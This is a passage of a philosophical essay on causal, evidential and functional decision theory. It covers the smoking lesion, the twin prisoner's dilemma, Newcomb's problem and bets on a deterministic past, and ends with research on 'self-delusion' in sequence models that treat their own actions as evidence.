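Kment concludes that an agent should value each option twice, once by conditioning on it, assuming that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and once causally, assuming that they don't. She should then average the two values, weighting each by how likely she thinks its assumption is. This is the same kind of calculation as the one with q, but q concerns the lesion and Kment's weights concern determinism, so the two can give different answers. If the lesion made people more likely to smoke but nothing determined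 what they did, q would be 0 and the woman would abstain, whereas she would smoke under Kment's theory.

### An intervention that is still evidence

Schwarz also doubts that agents are entitled to regard their choices as interventions. The lesion and the rest of the woman's brain may fully determine what she decides. She would still be making a choice, as a robot does, but no cause of her smoking would be independent of the lesion. Or there may be an independent cause that she doesn't control, such as random electrical fluctuations in her muscles. These would count as interventions in the technical sense, but she can't work out what she should decide from the effects of a muscle twitch.

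Even an independent choice can be evidence about the lesion. Suppose the smoker is certain that her choice and the lesion are unconnected, but her doctors disagree about how likely each is. One thinks that 90% of people in her town have the lesion and that there is a 90% chance that she will choose to smoke. The other thinks that both figures are 10%. She trusts them equally, so her credence that she has the lesion is 0.5. If she chooses to smoke, her choice supports the first doctor's view, and her credence in the lesion rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Conditioning on her choice therefore favors abstaining, even though she is sure that the lesion didn't influence her. Schwarz gives an example with this structure and credits the point to Stern.

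Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, tries to rescue Glymour and Meek's idea by setting stricter conditions for a genuine choice. Under one proposal, the agent must be certain of the chance that she will take each option. The doctors' disagreement about that chance then disappears, so her choice can't support one doctor over the other.

This doesn't help if she already knows about an effect of her choice. In one of Stern's examples, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking or a genetic disorder could be the cause, and the disorder is much more dangerous. If she takes up smoking, that may explain the low weight, so the disorder becomes less likely. Her decision is evidence against the disorder even if it is an intervention, though it can't change the baby's genes.

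To deal with this case, Stern suggests that a choice is genuine only if all its options are equally likely. The agent should then update on an intervention that makes the baby underweight, rather than on the low weight itself. Stern admits in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* that the condition may seem too strict, because upbringing, genes and personality incline people towards some options. It would exclude most people who are deciding whether to smoke, since 80% of those with the lesion smoke and 80% of those without it don't.

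Someone who accepts a strict condition can still tell the woman to smoke. They can hold that rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, so she should ignore the possibility that she isn't making one. This amounts to calculating with q = 1 even if she believes that q is low. It makes sense if she has nothing to decide when her choice depends on the lesion. But the lesion only makes smoking more likely. One in five people who have it abstain, and it is hard to believe that none of those who smoke had anything to decide.

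### The craving

Another defence of smoking is that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a taste for it, and the woman can tell whether she has that taste. Once she knows, she may learn nothing more about the lesion from whether she smokes. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the tickle of desire she feels. Stern names Ellery Eells and Huw Price, who both wrote about it in the 1980s, as prominent defenders.

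Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion crave cigarettes, and so do 10% of people without it. Suppose also that, whether or not they have the lesion, 87.5% of people who have the craving are smokers, compared with 12.5% of people who don't. These figures fit the original ones, because 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers still have the lesion. But among people with the craving, 90% of both smokers and non-smokers have the lesion.

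| | Smoking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| She has the craving | 109,000 | 108,000 |
| She doesn't | 893,000 | 892,000 |

Smoking is now 1,000 better under both conditioning and intervention. The craving is very bad news, but she has already had it, and abstaining can't change that.

The defence fails if the lesion influences her choice in a way she can't feel. It might weaken people's resolve as well as give them the craving, so that those who have it give in more often. Giving in would then be further evidence of the lesion. Stern describes the same weakness in problems about predictors, where a predictor may know both a person's inclinations and whether she acts on them. The tickle defence therefore gives the woman a good reason to raise q, but not to set it at 1. How high she can raise it depends on how much of the lesion's influence she can notice.

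### Whether there is anything to decide

Richard Jeffrey's theory values acts by conditioning, and he tried for years to reconcile it with the causal answer. He eventually decided that the smoker doesn't face a real decision. In *Chapter 4* of an online text from 1999, he compares such problems to Escher's picture of a staircase that always climbs yet returns to where it started, in which each step looks fine but the whole is impossible.

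His argument concerns how a person's credences change while she makes up her mind. In an ordinary decision, the chance of each outcome given each act stays the same as she leans towards one act or the other. Someone packing for a trip thinks an umbrella would keep her dry, however likely she is to pack it. In Jeffrey's version of Fisher's story, 30% of smokers have a bad gene. Of these, 90% will continue to smoke and 20% will get cancer. Of those with the good gene, 50% will continue and 1% will get cancer. So 9.3% of those who continue get cancer, compared with 2.5% of those who quit. On the values Jeffrey assigns, quitting is 1.8 units better at first. But if the smoker learned which gene she had, continuing would be better by 4.2 units with the bad gene or 4.96 with the good one. As she makes up her mind, the chance of cancer given each act changes, while the chance given each gene stays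 the same.

Jeffrey concludes that such a smoker is really trying to discover how her mind "is already made up". Her gene fixes her chance of continuing to smoke at either 90% or 50%, and she doesn't know which. She can hope that she will continue, since that is the better outcome with either gene, but continuing and quitting aren't options for her.

He also complains that these problems contain too much information. In the lesion problem, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, while 80% of people with the lesion and 20% of people without it smoke. Together, these imply that exactly half of all people smoke. If the woman applies all these figures to herself, her credence that she will smoke must be 0.5, and she can't move towards a decision without giving up at least one of the figures.

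Jeffrey's account fits people who have tried to quit many times. He describes their lives as cycles of "temptation, resolution and betrayal", and someone who has been through several may reasonably doubt that deciding to quit would make her quit. For her, the link from decision to act has partly failed, as it had for the woman with the paralysed arm. But Jeffrey's account is less convincing for a woman wondering whether to smoke her first cigarette. The lesion gives her a taste for smoking, but she will still leave the packet on the shelf if she decides to.

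James Joyce answered Jeffrey in 2007 with his evidential autonomy thesis, in passages that Liu and Price quote. Joyce argues that while the woman is deciding, she may ignore the statistics about what she is likely to do, so she can move from a probability of 0.5 to certainty by making up her mind. He concludes that she faces a real decision and that evidential decision theory gets it wrong.

*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* objects that this reply relies on a flawed notion of justification. But even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that she may believe she will smoke, not what she should then believe about the lesion, which is what q is about. That depends on which of the original figures she keeps.

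| What she keeps fixed | What happens as she decides to smoke |
|---|---|
| 80% of smokers have the lesion | She becomes certain that she will smoke, and her credence in the lesion rises to 0.8 |
| 80% of people with the lesion smoke, and 20% of people without it | She can't become more than 80% confident that she will smoke, and at that point she is certain that she has the lesion |
| Half of all people have the lesion | She becomes certain that she will smoke, and her credence in the lesion stays at 0.5 |

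Joyce (2009) discusses the first two approaches in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, using a lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot a king but also makes their hands shake. He calls the first "free" updating and associates it with a libertarian view of free will. The second, "constrained" updating, suits a person who thinks that the statistics apply to her as they do to anyone else, however strongly she feels inclined to act. Joyce leans towards the second but says that he has no principled argument against the first. Treating the choice as an intervention requires the third approach. Joyce doesn't need that approach to recommend smoking, because causal decision theory recommends smoking whatever the smoker's credence that she has the lesion.

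### How things look to the person deciding

Price defends the third approach, at least for ordinary cases. In a 1993 paper that Liu and Price quote, he says that a contemplated action always seems to the agent to have no outside cause. Agents therefore treat their free actions as "probabilistically independent of everything except their effects". On this view, the woman doesn't need evidence for her independence, because she takes it for granted whenever she deliberates. While she is deciding, she doesn't see the correlation between smoking and the lesion that a doctor sees in medical records.

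Price thinks we should understand causation from this standpoint. Price and Liu, in *Click Bait for Causalists*, ask whether it is rational to do A in order to get B because A causes B, or the other way round. Price prefers the second answer, that A causes B because it is rational to do A in order to get B. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) supports this answer with a comparison to chance. Lewis held that nobody understands chance without understanding how it guides credence. For example, someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should normally have a credence of 0.5 that it will. Price proposes that, in the same way, it is part of what causation is that beliefs about causes guide an agent's credences about what will happen if she acts.

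If Price is right, causal and evidential decision theory should never disagree. He sides with the causal theorists in realistic cases and with the evidential theorists in supernatural ones, where the correlation between act and outcome remains even given everything the agent knows about herself. He says that causation is strange in the supernatural cases, not that it differs from evidence there.

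The proposal explains why people care about causes, which is otherwise hard to explain. But suppose the correlation between smoking and the lesion proved just as persistent. Price would apparently have to say that the woman can avoid the lesion by not smoking, although she either has it already or doesn't. If researchers tossed coins to decide who smoked, the lesion would be equally common among smokers and nonsmokers. Price could reply that a coin toss isn't a decision and so doesn't show what decisions bring about. But that reply would protect the woman's belief in her own independence too well, because any correlation that seemed to refute it would count as an effect of her choice.

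### Scanning the people who chose

It is better to treat the claim that her choice is independent of the lesion as an ordinary claim that could be false. We can't test this claim with records of who smoked and who fell ill. According to *Inference, Intervention, and Prediction*, such records alone don't even show whether stopping people from smoking would reduce lung cancer. A trial in which a coin toss decides who smokes would show that, but it wouldn't show whether choices depend on the lesion, because the participants wouldn't be choosing whether to smoke.

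To estimate q, researchers would need to find people who know all about the lesion and have thought about smoking as carefully as the woman has, let them choose whether to smoke, and then scan them for the lesion. If 80% of those who chose to smoke had the lesion and only 20% of the others did, knowledge and careful thought would have made no difference, and she would have no reason to think her own choice independent. If the figures were 65% and 35%, she might suppose that half of these people had chosen independently, and set q at 0.5. The researchers could also test whether the lesion influences choices by removing it from a random half of the group beforehand and seeing whether fewer people in that half chose to smoke.

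Results good enough to justify smoking would be hard to get. With these stakes, conditioning favours abstaining if the lesion is even about 0.1 percentage points more common among those who choose to smoke. Jeffrey makes the same point about a similar problem, where "a tiny bit will do". If about half the people in the study had the lesion, the researchers would need nearly four million in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. If a study of a few thousand people found no difference, the woman could reasonably be much more confident that her choice was independent of the lesion, but not 99.8% confident.

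She might reply that the results don't apply to her because she knows her own mind better than the people in the study knew theirs. The researchers could ask everyone beforehand how well they know their own minds, then compare lesion rates among those who gave the same answer as she did.

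## Two identical programs that must each cooperate or defect

Unlike the smoker, who can only compare herself with people who resemble her, a program can have an exact copy and can infer the copy's choice from its own.

In Taylor's example, an agent runs on a computer, C. Another computer, C′, has the same program, starts in the same state and receives the same inputs. Each computer must cooperate or defect, and they can't communicate. The agent gets 10 if C′ cooperates, and 1 more if C defects.

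| | C′ cooperates | C′ defects |
|---|---|---|
| C cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| C defects | 11 | 1 |

If C′ faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed, this is a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. C and C′ always do the same thing, so the agent gets either 10 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect.

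### What cooperating is worth

Suppose an engineer overwrites C's output at the last moment. Nothing she does to C affects C′. If q is the agent's credence that C′ will cooperate, setting C's output to "cooperate" has an expected payoff of 10q and setting it to "defect" has an expected payoff of 10q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so an agent that follows causal decision theory defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

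Taylor's own agent considers what follows from "my action" rather than from interventions on C. It believes that it effectively runs on C, so if it cooperates, C cooperates, and so does C′, which has the same program and inputs. If the agent defects, both computers defect. It therefore compares 10 with 1, and cooperates.

The two agents agree about the machines and the payoffs. They differ only in what they hold fixed when they imagine acting differently.

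An agent that follows evidential decision theory also cooperates, and it can do so even if the copy is imperfect. Let p be the probability that C′ does the same as C, whichever C does. Cooperating is worth 10p. If C defects, C′ cooperates with probability 1 − p, so defecting is worth 10(1 − p) + 1, or 11 − 10p. Cooperating is therefore better when p is greater than 0.55.

| p | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
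|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

The threshold can be much lower. *Functional Decision Theory* has a version in which the twin's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 and defecting adds $1,000, so p only has to exceed 0.5005. Two strangers with similar upbringings might match that often. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that two women who are similar but not identical should defect in a prisoner's dilemma, as causal decision theory recommends.

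### A predictor in place of the twin

The philosopher Robert Nozick published a closely related puzzle, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A woman faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice. He put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

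If she conditions on her choice, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. If she intervenes on her choice, the contents of the opaque box stay the same and taking both is worth 1,000 more. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the twin dilemma has the same structure, with the twin's cooperation in place of the predictor's million. Jeffrey's doubt about whether the smoker has anything to decide also applies here.

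Newcomb's problem also looks like the smoker's problem, since in both, a fact that the agent can't now affect is worth 1,000,000 and her choice is worth 1,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational person must treat the two alike, either taking both boxes and smoking, or taking one box and abstaining. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree in *Functional Decision Theory*. They imagine offering a causal decision theorist two binding contracts. One, which takes effect before the prediction, forces her to take only the opaque box. She signs it gladly, because it will cause the predictor to fill the box. The other forces her not to smoke, and she refuses it, because it won't improve her chance of avoiding cancer.

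The contracts do show that a predictor who examines her, unlike a lesion, can respond to how she is going to decide. But the contract is useful to her only because she signs it before the prediction, and she would pay nothing for it once the predictor has left.

### The distant whiteboard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that an agent really can control things it has no causal influence on. He imagines that he is a deterministic program with a perfect copy, so far away that no signal could pass between them before both had chosen. They are in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard, and the copy writes whatever Carlsmith writes. If someone offered him ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, he would fail. Carlsmith concludes that for practical purposes he decides what the copy writes, and that he would be crazy to defect against it.

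He also complains that causal decision theory requires an agent to compare payoffs that it shouldn't expect. Suppose, in Taylor's example, that the agent is 99% sure that C′ will defect. Then q is 0.01, so cooperating is worth 0.1 and defecting is worth 1.1. But an agent that cooperates with a perfect copy always gets 10. A causal decision theorist can reply that 0.1 measures what cooperating would bring about, given what the agent now believes about C′, and isn't a forecast of what cooperators receive. That reply is consistent, but it means that the agent knowingly bases its choice on a payoff that no cooperator will receive.

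Carlsmith says that outcomes in which the two copies act differently are impossible. One of his readers replied that, by this standard, only one outcome is possible. If the program in fact defects, mutual cooperation is just as impossible as cooperation by only one copy. Supposing that the program cooperates contradicts what it does, so one can prove from that supposition both that the copy would have cooperated and that it would still have defected. The same problem arose when the robot at the fork imagined turning right. To justify comparing 10 with 1, Carlsmith needs a reason to let the programs' shared output vary while still requiring the two outputs to match.

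### Two calculators and one sum

Functional decision theory gives a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both work out 6288 + 1048 and display 7336. Neither calculator affects the other, but both displays depend on what the sum is. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours aren't connected in this way, because one would still be pink even if the other had been green.

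When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it. An agent that follows their theory imagines its decision function having a different output, changes whatever depends on that output in the imagined case, and holds everything else fixed. The agent cooperates with its twin because the twin's act depends on the output, and it takes one box because a good predictor's forecast does too. It smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on the output. The theory agrees with conditioning about twins and predictors, and with intervention about lesions.

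The theory needs a way to tell which things depend on a function's output. Given a graph of these dependencies, the agent can calculate with them much as a causal decision theorist calculates with causes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to draw such a graph from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

### Who controls the copy

Nate Soares objects to the word "you" in Carlsmith's claim that you control what your copy writes. He thinks the decision procedure that both copies follow controls what each of them writes. He imagines one person using a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and then betting on the result. Later, someone else works out whether 1331 is prime, which includes the same division. It would be odd to say that this longer calculation was responsible for the bet. Soares thinks that a whole person is likewise a longer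 calculation than the procedure she uses to make a simple choice.

This explains why people can match in one task and not in another. Two strangers may both work out that they should cooperate in a simple game. If they each had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, they would draw different pictures, because the drawings depend on much more of what they are like. A predictor might foresee that Soares will take one box without knowing what he would draw. So Soares says that his decision procedure controls what happens after each place and time at which something runs it, not that he personally controls the past. If there were two exact copies of him, "you" would refer to both, and neither would control the other.

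Carlsmith asked Soares whether he doesn't control the output of his own algorithm. Soares answered that the algorithm controls what *he* does. He said he has already settled on a rule for such problems, so the rest of his personality doesn't affect the result. He granted that much more of a person's personality affects the decision if she is still undecided about Newcomb's problem. They agreed that they differed partly over how to use the word "you".

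Soares's view makes the whiteboard example less strange, because nobody has to move a distant arm. But a causal decision theorist can accept that both copies act as they do because they share a procedure, and she will still ask why the agent on C should count what happens at C′ among the results of its decision.

### The case that the control is imaginary

Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* describes a choice where this question has an especially clear answer. A woman must take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty, which always hold the same amount of money. A predictor put $100 in each if he foresaw that she would take Lefty, and $10 in each if he foresaw that she would take Righty. She is certain that he was right. If she values each box by conditioning on taking it, Lefty is worth $100 and Righty is worth $10, so she would pay almost $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty.

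Suppose a friend can see inside the boxes. Whether the friend sees $100 in both or $10 in both, the friend thinks paying for Lefty is a waste of money. According to Gallow, causal decision theorists think Lefty is tempting because the woman confuses control over her beliefs with control over the world. As she leans towards Lefty, she should become more confident that the boxes hold $100, but her leaning doesn't change how much money is in them.

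The same argument can be made about the twin dilemma. An onlooker who saw what C′ had done would say that the agent on C would get 1 more by defecting, whether C′ had cooperated or defected. But if she saw C′ cooperate, she would also know that C was about to cooperate. If she told the agent what she had seen, C would have an input that C′ had lacked, and the two might no longer make the same choice. Carlsmith notices a similar problem with a light that comes on once the copy has chosen. Some agents would see the light, decide that it was too late to influence the copy, and defect, although their copies had cooperated without seeing it.

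So if the onlooker gives her advice to one of two exact twins, the two are no longer exactly alike. This makes the advice less useful, but it doesn't refute Gallow's diagnosis, because the agent could still be mistaking control over its beliefs about C′ for control over C′.

### Overwriting one machine or editing the program

The engineer can test for control in two ways. She can run both machines many times and overwrite C's output in a random half of the runs. C′ will cooperate equally often whether or not she overwrites C's output, so that output doesn't control what C′ does. She can also edit the program before loading it onto the two machines. If she changes it from cooperating to defecting, both machines defect, so the program controls what both do.

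Carlsmith, Soares and Gallow would all predict these results. They disagree about which of the engineer's changes better models the agent deciding differently. When the agent decides, the program runs once on C and once on C′. The agent makes neither of the engineer's changes, since it can't change its own output from outside and doesn't rewrite the file loaded onto both machines.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows how to draw the two changes. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A mechanised graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. For an agent's decision, D, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, D̃, and an arrow runs from D̃ to D.

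In Newcomb's problem, the predictor bases his prediction on the woman's decision rule, D̃. Arrows therefore run from D̃ to the way he makes his prediction, then to the prediction, and then to the money. Another arrow runs from D̃ to her decision, D. The intervention do(D=d) cuts this arrow, so her decision changes but the prediction doesn't, and she should take both boxes. The intervention do(D̃=d̃) changes her rule, and therefore both her decision and the prediction, so she should take one box. Conditioning on D cuts no arrows, so her decision is evidence about her rule, which is evidence about the prediction.

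The twins' graph depends on what D̃ stands for. Each machine compiles the shared source code into a program it can run. If D̃ is the compiled program on C, the source code is a common cause of D̃ and the twin's rule, and changing D̃ doesn't affect the twin. But D̃ could instead stand for what the source code compiles into wherever it is compiled. An arrow then runs from D̃ to the twin's rule, so changing D̃ also changes the twin's rule. MacDermott and colleagues call this kind of graph a logical-causal model.

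| What the agent does in its calculation | Newcomb's problem | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on its decision | One box | Cooperate |
| Intervenes on its decision | Both boxes | Defect |
| Intervenes on its rule in a physical model | One box | Defect |
| Intervenes on its rule in a logical-causal model | One box | Cooperate |

The third row is the surprising one, since an agent that chooses a rule instead of an act wins Newcomb's million without any special idea of causation, because the predictor responds to the rule. But it still defects against its twin, because the compiled program on C has no effect on the one on C′.

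MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could learn the probabilities it needs. For a physical intervention, it could in principle run a trial, assigning acts or rules at random to agents like itself and recording what they earn. For a logical intervention, MacDermott and colleagues say nobody yet knows how an agent could learn them, even in principle.

Editing the shared file shows what both machines would do with a different program. It does not provide the missing experiment, because a causal decision theorist can describe the edit as an ordinary intervention on the source code. It also works only if there is one file to edit, and Yudkowsky and Soares want their theory to cover humans and aliens who have independently built machines that compute the same function. In that case, the engineer would have to edit two programs, and she would edit both only if she already thought that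 they should change together.

The agent correctly believes that C′ will do whatever it does, and anyone can check this by comparing the outputs. Its belief that it controls C′ fails one test, because overwriting C's output doesn't change what C′ does. Editing the program they share can change what C′ does, but this supports the belief only if "the agent" means the program rather than the single run of it on C.

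### Bets on the past

A copy can also be distant in time. Carlsmith imagines being copied on Monday, with the copy locked away, and then making a choice on Friday. If someone then runs Monday's copy with Friday's inputs, it makes the same choice. Carlsmith claims that on Friday he settled what Monday's program had always been going to do, without changing anything about Monday. The engineer's test gives the same result as before, because if she overwrites his output on Friday, the locked-up copy's choice doesn't change.

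If determinism is true, everyone is related to the past in roughly this way. Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* uses this to construct bets that seem to count against causal decision theory. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* gives a simple example. A person who accepts the bet wins $1 if the past and the laws of nature determine that she accepts it, and loses $1 otherwise. If she is certain of determinism, she can be certain that accepting will win her $1.

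The bet about raising an arm that Kment discussed is harder for causal decision theorists, because their theory tells the man to raise his arm even though he knows he will lose money by doing so. Ahmed thinks the man should keep his arm down. He sees a decision as a choice between roads that were always separate, rather than as a fork in one road. When the man keeps his arm down, he believes he is in a world whose past was always going to lead to that choice.

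Schwarz points out in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that if the bet is on whether the past *causes* the man to keep his arm down, he can make that false by raising it. He then controls whether he wins, so causal decision theory also tells him to keep his arm down. The same is true if a bookmaker settles the bet by watching his arm. The bet is a problem for causal decision theory only if it is on whether the world was in a state long ago (say, 10,000 years ago) that, together with a particular set of laws, entails that he keeps his arm down.

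Schwarz thinks this version looks like Newcomb's problem, with the ancient state of the world in place of the prediction, and leans towards raising the arm. But he has no strong intuition, and is tempted to say there is no fact about what the man should do. In *Decision-making under determinism*, he says the underlying difficulty is that the man controls neither the past nor the laws, but together they settle what he does. The man therefore can't hold both fixed while he imagines doing something else.

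Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that this is a problem for almost every existing decision theory. Suppose a woman is confident that a deterministic theory, L, is true. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, entails that she raises her hand now. If someone asks her whether L is true, and she must raise her hand for "yes" or keep it down for "no", she should surely raise it. Suppose instead that she very much wants H to be true and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. By causal reasoning she should keep it down, since she can't affect what happened in 1900. But no theory that values an option by supposing that she takes it can recommend raising her hand in the first case and keeping it down in the second.

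1. If she raises her hand and L is true, H must be true. So, supposing that she raises it, L is no more probable than H.
2. If she is to keep her hand down however much she cares about H, then H must be no more probable supposing that she raises it than supposing that she doesn't.
3. If she keeps her hand down, H can be true only if L is false. So, supposing that she keeps it down, H is no more probable than the falsity of L.
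4. It follows that "yes" is no more likely to be a true answer, supposing she gives it, than "no" is, supposing she gives that. She therefore has no reason to answer "yes", however confident she is of L.

An evidential decision theorist avoids the conflict by raising her hand for the sake of H. A causal decision theorist must give up something that seemed obvious. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) suggest rejecting the causal answer in bets on the past but keeping it in Newcomb's problem.

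They describe Simone, who is certain of determinism and can bet on a claim about the past that she thinks is 99% likely. The bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if the claim is true and loses her $10 if it is false. Under standard causal decision theory, the expected value of betting is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But Simone also knows that if the claim is true, the past and the laws of nature determine that she won't bet. She could win the car only if the laws were different, so if she bets, she will lose $10.

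Sandgren and Williamson propose that an agent should ignore outcomes that it knows would violate the laws. Simone then values betting at −10 and refuses. The man with the arm ignores the outcome in which he raises it although the past determined that he wouldn't, so raising it is worth −1 and keeping it down is worth 1. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes and finding the million would break no law that the woman knows of, so she counts all four outcomes and takes both boxes.

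The proposal seems right about Simone, who would be betting on a miracle. But it has an odd consequence for the twins. If the agent is certain that C and C′ are perfect deterministic copies with the same inputs, it seems the agent should also ignore the outcomes in which they differ. It then compares 10 with 1 and cooperates. If the agent thinks there is even a small chance that the copy is imperfect, it can't be certain that a mismatch would violate the laws, so it counts all four outcomes and defects.

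Sandgren and Williamson consider relaxing the requirement of certainty, which might make the change less abrupt. But if being 99% sure were enough to exclude a mismatch between twins, it would presumably also be enough to exclude a mismatch between an agent's choice and a prediction made by running what is almost certainly a perfect copy of the agent. The agent would then take one box, and causal decision theorists would lose the answer they most wanted to keep, which is to take both boxes.

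## Machines with a wrong model of their own influence

Whether an agent controls its twin depends on what we count as the agent, and no experiment on the two computers can settle that. Some machines are more clearly wrong about their own influence. Their error follows from how they calculate, so we can write down the false number they produce and compare it with what happens.

### A guess taken for evidence

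In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues study machines that act by imitation. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns from recorded sequences to predict what comes next. Engineers can turn it into an agent by having it do whatever it predicts an expert would do.

In the simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model has seen many recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

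The model forecasts the expert's games well. It gives each box a probability of 0.5 until the expert opens one, then correctly predicts a prize. When the model has to play, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it picks the left box, it treats that choice as it would treat one in a recording, as the act of someone who knew where the prize was. It then assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being on the left. It would do the same for the right box. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Over many games, the model predicts a prize every time but finds a frog half the time.

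The model goes wrong when it updates on its own output as if the expert had chosen the box. It multiplies its credence in each location by the probability that the expert would open the left box if the prize were there, which is 1 for the left box and 0 for the right. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the output as an intervention, which removes this factor and leaves the credence at 0.5.

Later evidence also affects the two calculations differently. Suppose that before the box opens, a sensor that is right 60% of the time signals that the prize is not on the left.

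| How the model treats its own output | Credence in "left" after the output | Credence in "left" after the signal |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 1 | 1 |
| As an intervention | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The 0.4 comes from (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). The sensor has no effect on the deluded model because fallible evidence can't change a credence of 1.

The remedy works only if the model has correct information about what causes what. If a stagehand put the prize in whichever box the player chose, choosing the left box would cause the prize to be there. Recordings of that game could be identical to recordings of the expert, so the recordings alone can't show which calculation is right.

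### Learning the wrong lesson from failure

A model can delude itself even when it is uncertain. Ortega and colleagues also describe a slot machine with five arms, where one arm pays out 75% of the time and the others each pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model imitates this expert without knowing which arm is best.

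Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first, when its credence that arm 3 is the best is 0.2. The expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other, so if the model treats its own pull as evidence, its credence rises to 0.6. If the arm then pays nothing, the credence falls to 0.33, which is still higher than before the pull. It should have fallen from 0.2 to about 0.08. Each time an arm fails to pay, the deluded model doubles the odds that this arm is the best one rather than any particular other arm, because the pull multiplies those odds by 6 and the failure multiplies them by 1/3.

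Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times, for twenty rounds each time. The model that treated its pulls as evidence settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. In one run it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only 5 times. The model that treated its pulls as interventions tried more arms at the start and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of every run. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the results.

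The same thing can happen in conversation, since a language model's earlier words become part of the text from which it predicts the next ones. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is asked about a research paper and guesses that its author is Maxwell. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model goes on as if its guess were established. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be large unless the text already reveals most of what its human writers knew.

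In 2021, Ortega and colleagues proposed a way of training that avoids the problem. The model predicts what the expert would do and acts on its own prediction. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what they would have done in the same position, and training adjusts the prediction towards that. The model thus practises continuing from actions it chose without knowing the hidden fact. But an expert has to be present throughout, because recordings don't show how the game would have gone on once the model departs from what the expert did. Ortega and colleagues regarded this as an open problem.

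Douglas and colleagues showed that a model can also recover without an expert, by training further on its own attempts and their real results. They built a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were always the same and five varied from game to game, and the experts in the recordings knew all 15. A small model trained on these recordings learned the ten fixed digits. It also learned that the lock opens once someone has set the last five switches, which is true when an expert sets them but not when the model guesses.

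Their measure of delusion compares the model's predicted probability that the lock will open with the true probability. It was 1.39 after training on the experts and 0.18 after further training on the model's own games. The model's rate of finding the code only rose from 16.3% to 17.1%, which makes sense because knowing that one is guessing doesn't reveal the code. A model trained without any expert games found the code only 0.05% of the time, so the expert games were useful despite the delusion they caused.

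Developers routinely train language models on their own outputs to turn them into assistants. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this training helps partly because it reduces self-delusion, but their experiments used small models and simple games, so the results don't show how large the effect is in a commercial system.

### How to tell an action from an observation

To treat its actions as interventions, an agent must know which events are its actions. Ortega (2015) asked how a subject could know this in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*.

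He imagines a visitor from another planet who doesn't know whether the weather controls the barometer or the barometer controls the weather. She gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5. Each reading goes with its usual weather three times out of four, and both hypotheses predict this equally well, so she could watch for years without learning which is true.

But she can also set the barometer herself. Suppose she sets it to the reading that usually goes with sunshine, and then it rains. The chance of rain was 1/4 if the barometer controls the weather, and 1/2 if the weather controls the barometer, since her act then made no difference. Her credence that the weather controls the barometer therefore rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. If she had seen the same reading and rain without setting the barometer, her credence would have stayed at 1/2.

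She learns something from the rain only because she counts the reading as her own doing, but the reading itself doesn't show that she set it. Before she acted, she gave each reading a probability of 1/2. After the intervention, the reading she chose has a probability of 1 in her model and is independent of whatever came before. Ortega points out that her new probabilities don't record the old ones, so she can't tell from them whether the reading was always independent or became so because she set it.

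He leaves open what criterion a subject uses to classify an event as an action, how arbitrary that criterion is, and whether she has to learn it as she learns other hypotheses. He also leaves open whether she gains anything from distinguishing herself from the world. The visitor's experiment and the slot machine suggest that she does. If she mistakes her actions for observations, she sees evidence that isn't there, and the opposite mistake makes her ignore evidence she has. For example, a language model that mistook a user's correction for its own output would learn nothing from the fact that the user had made it.

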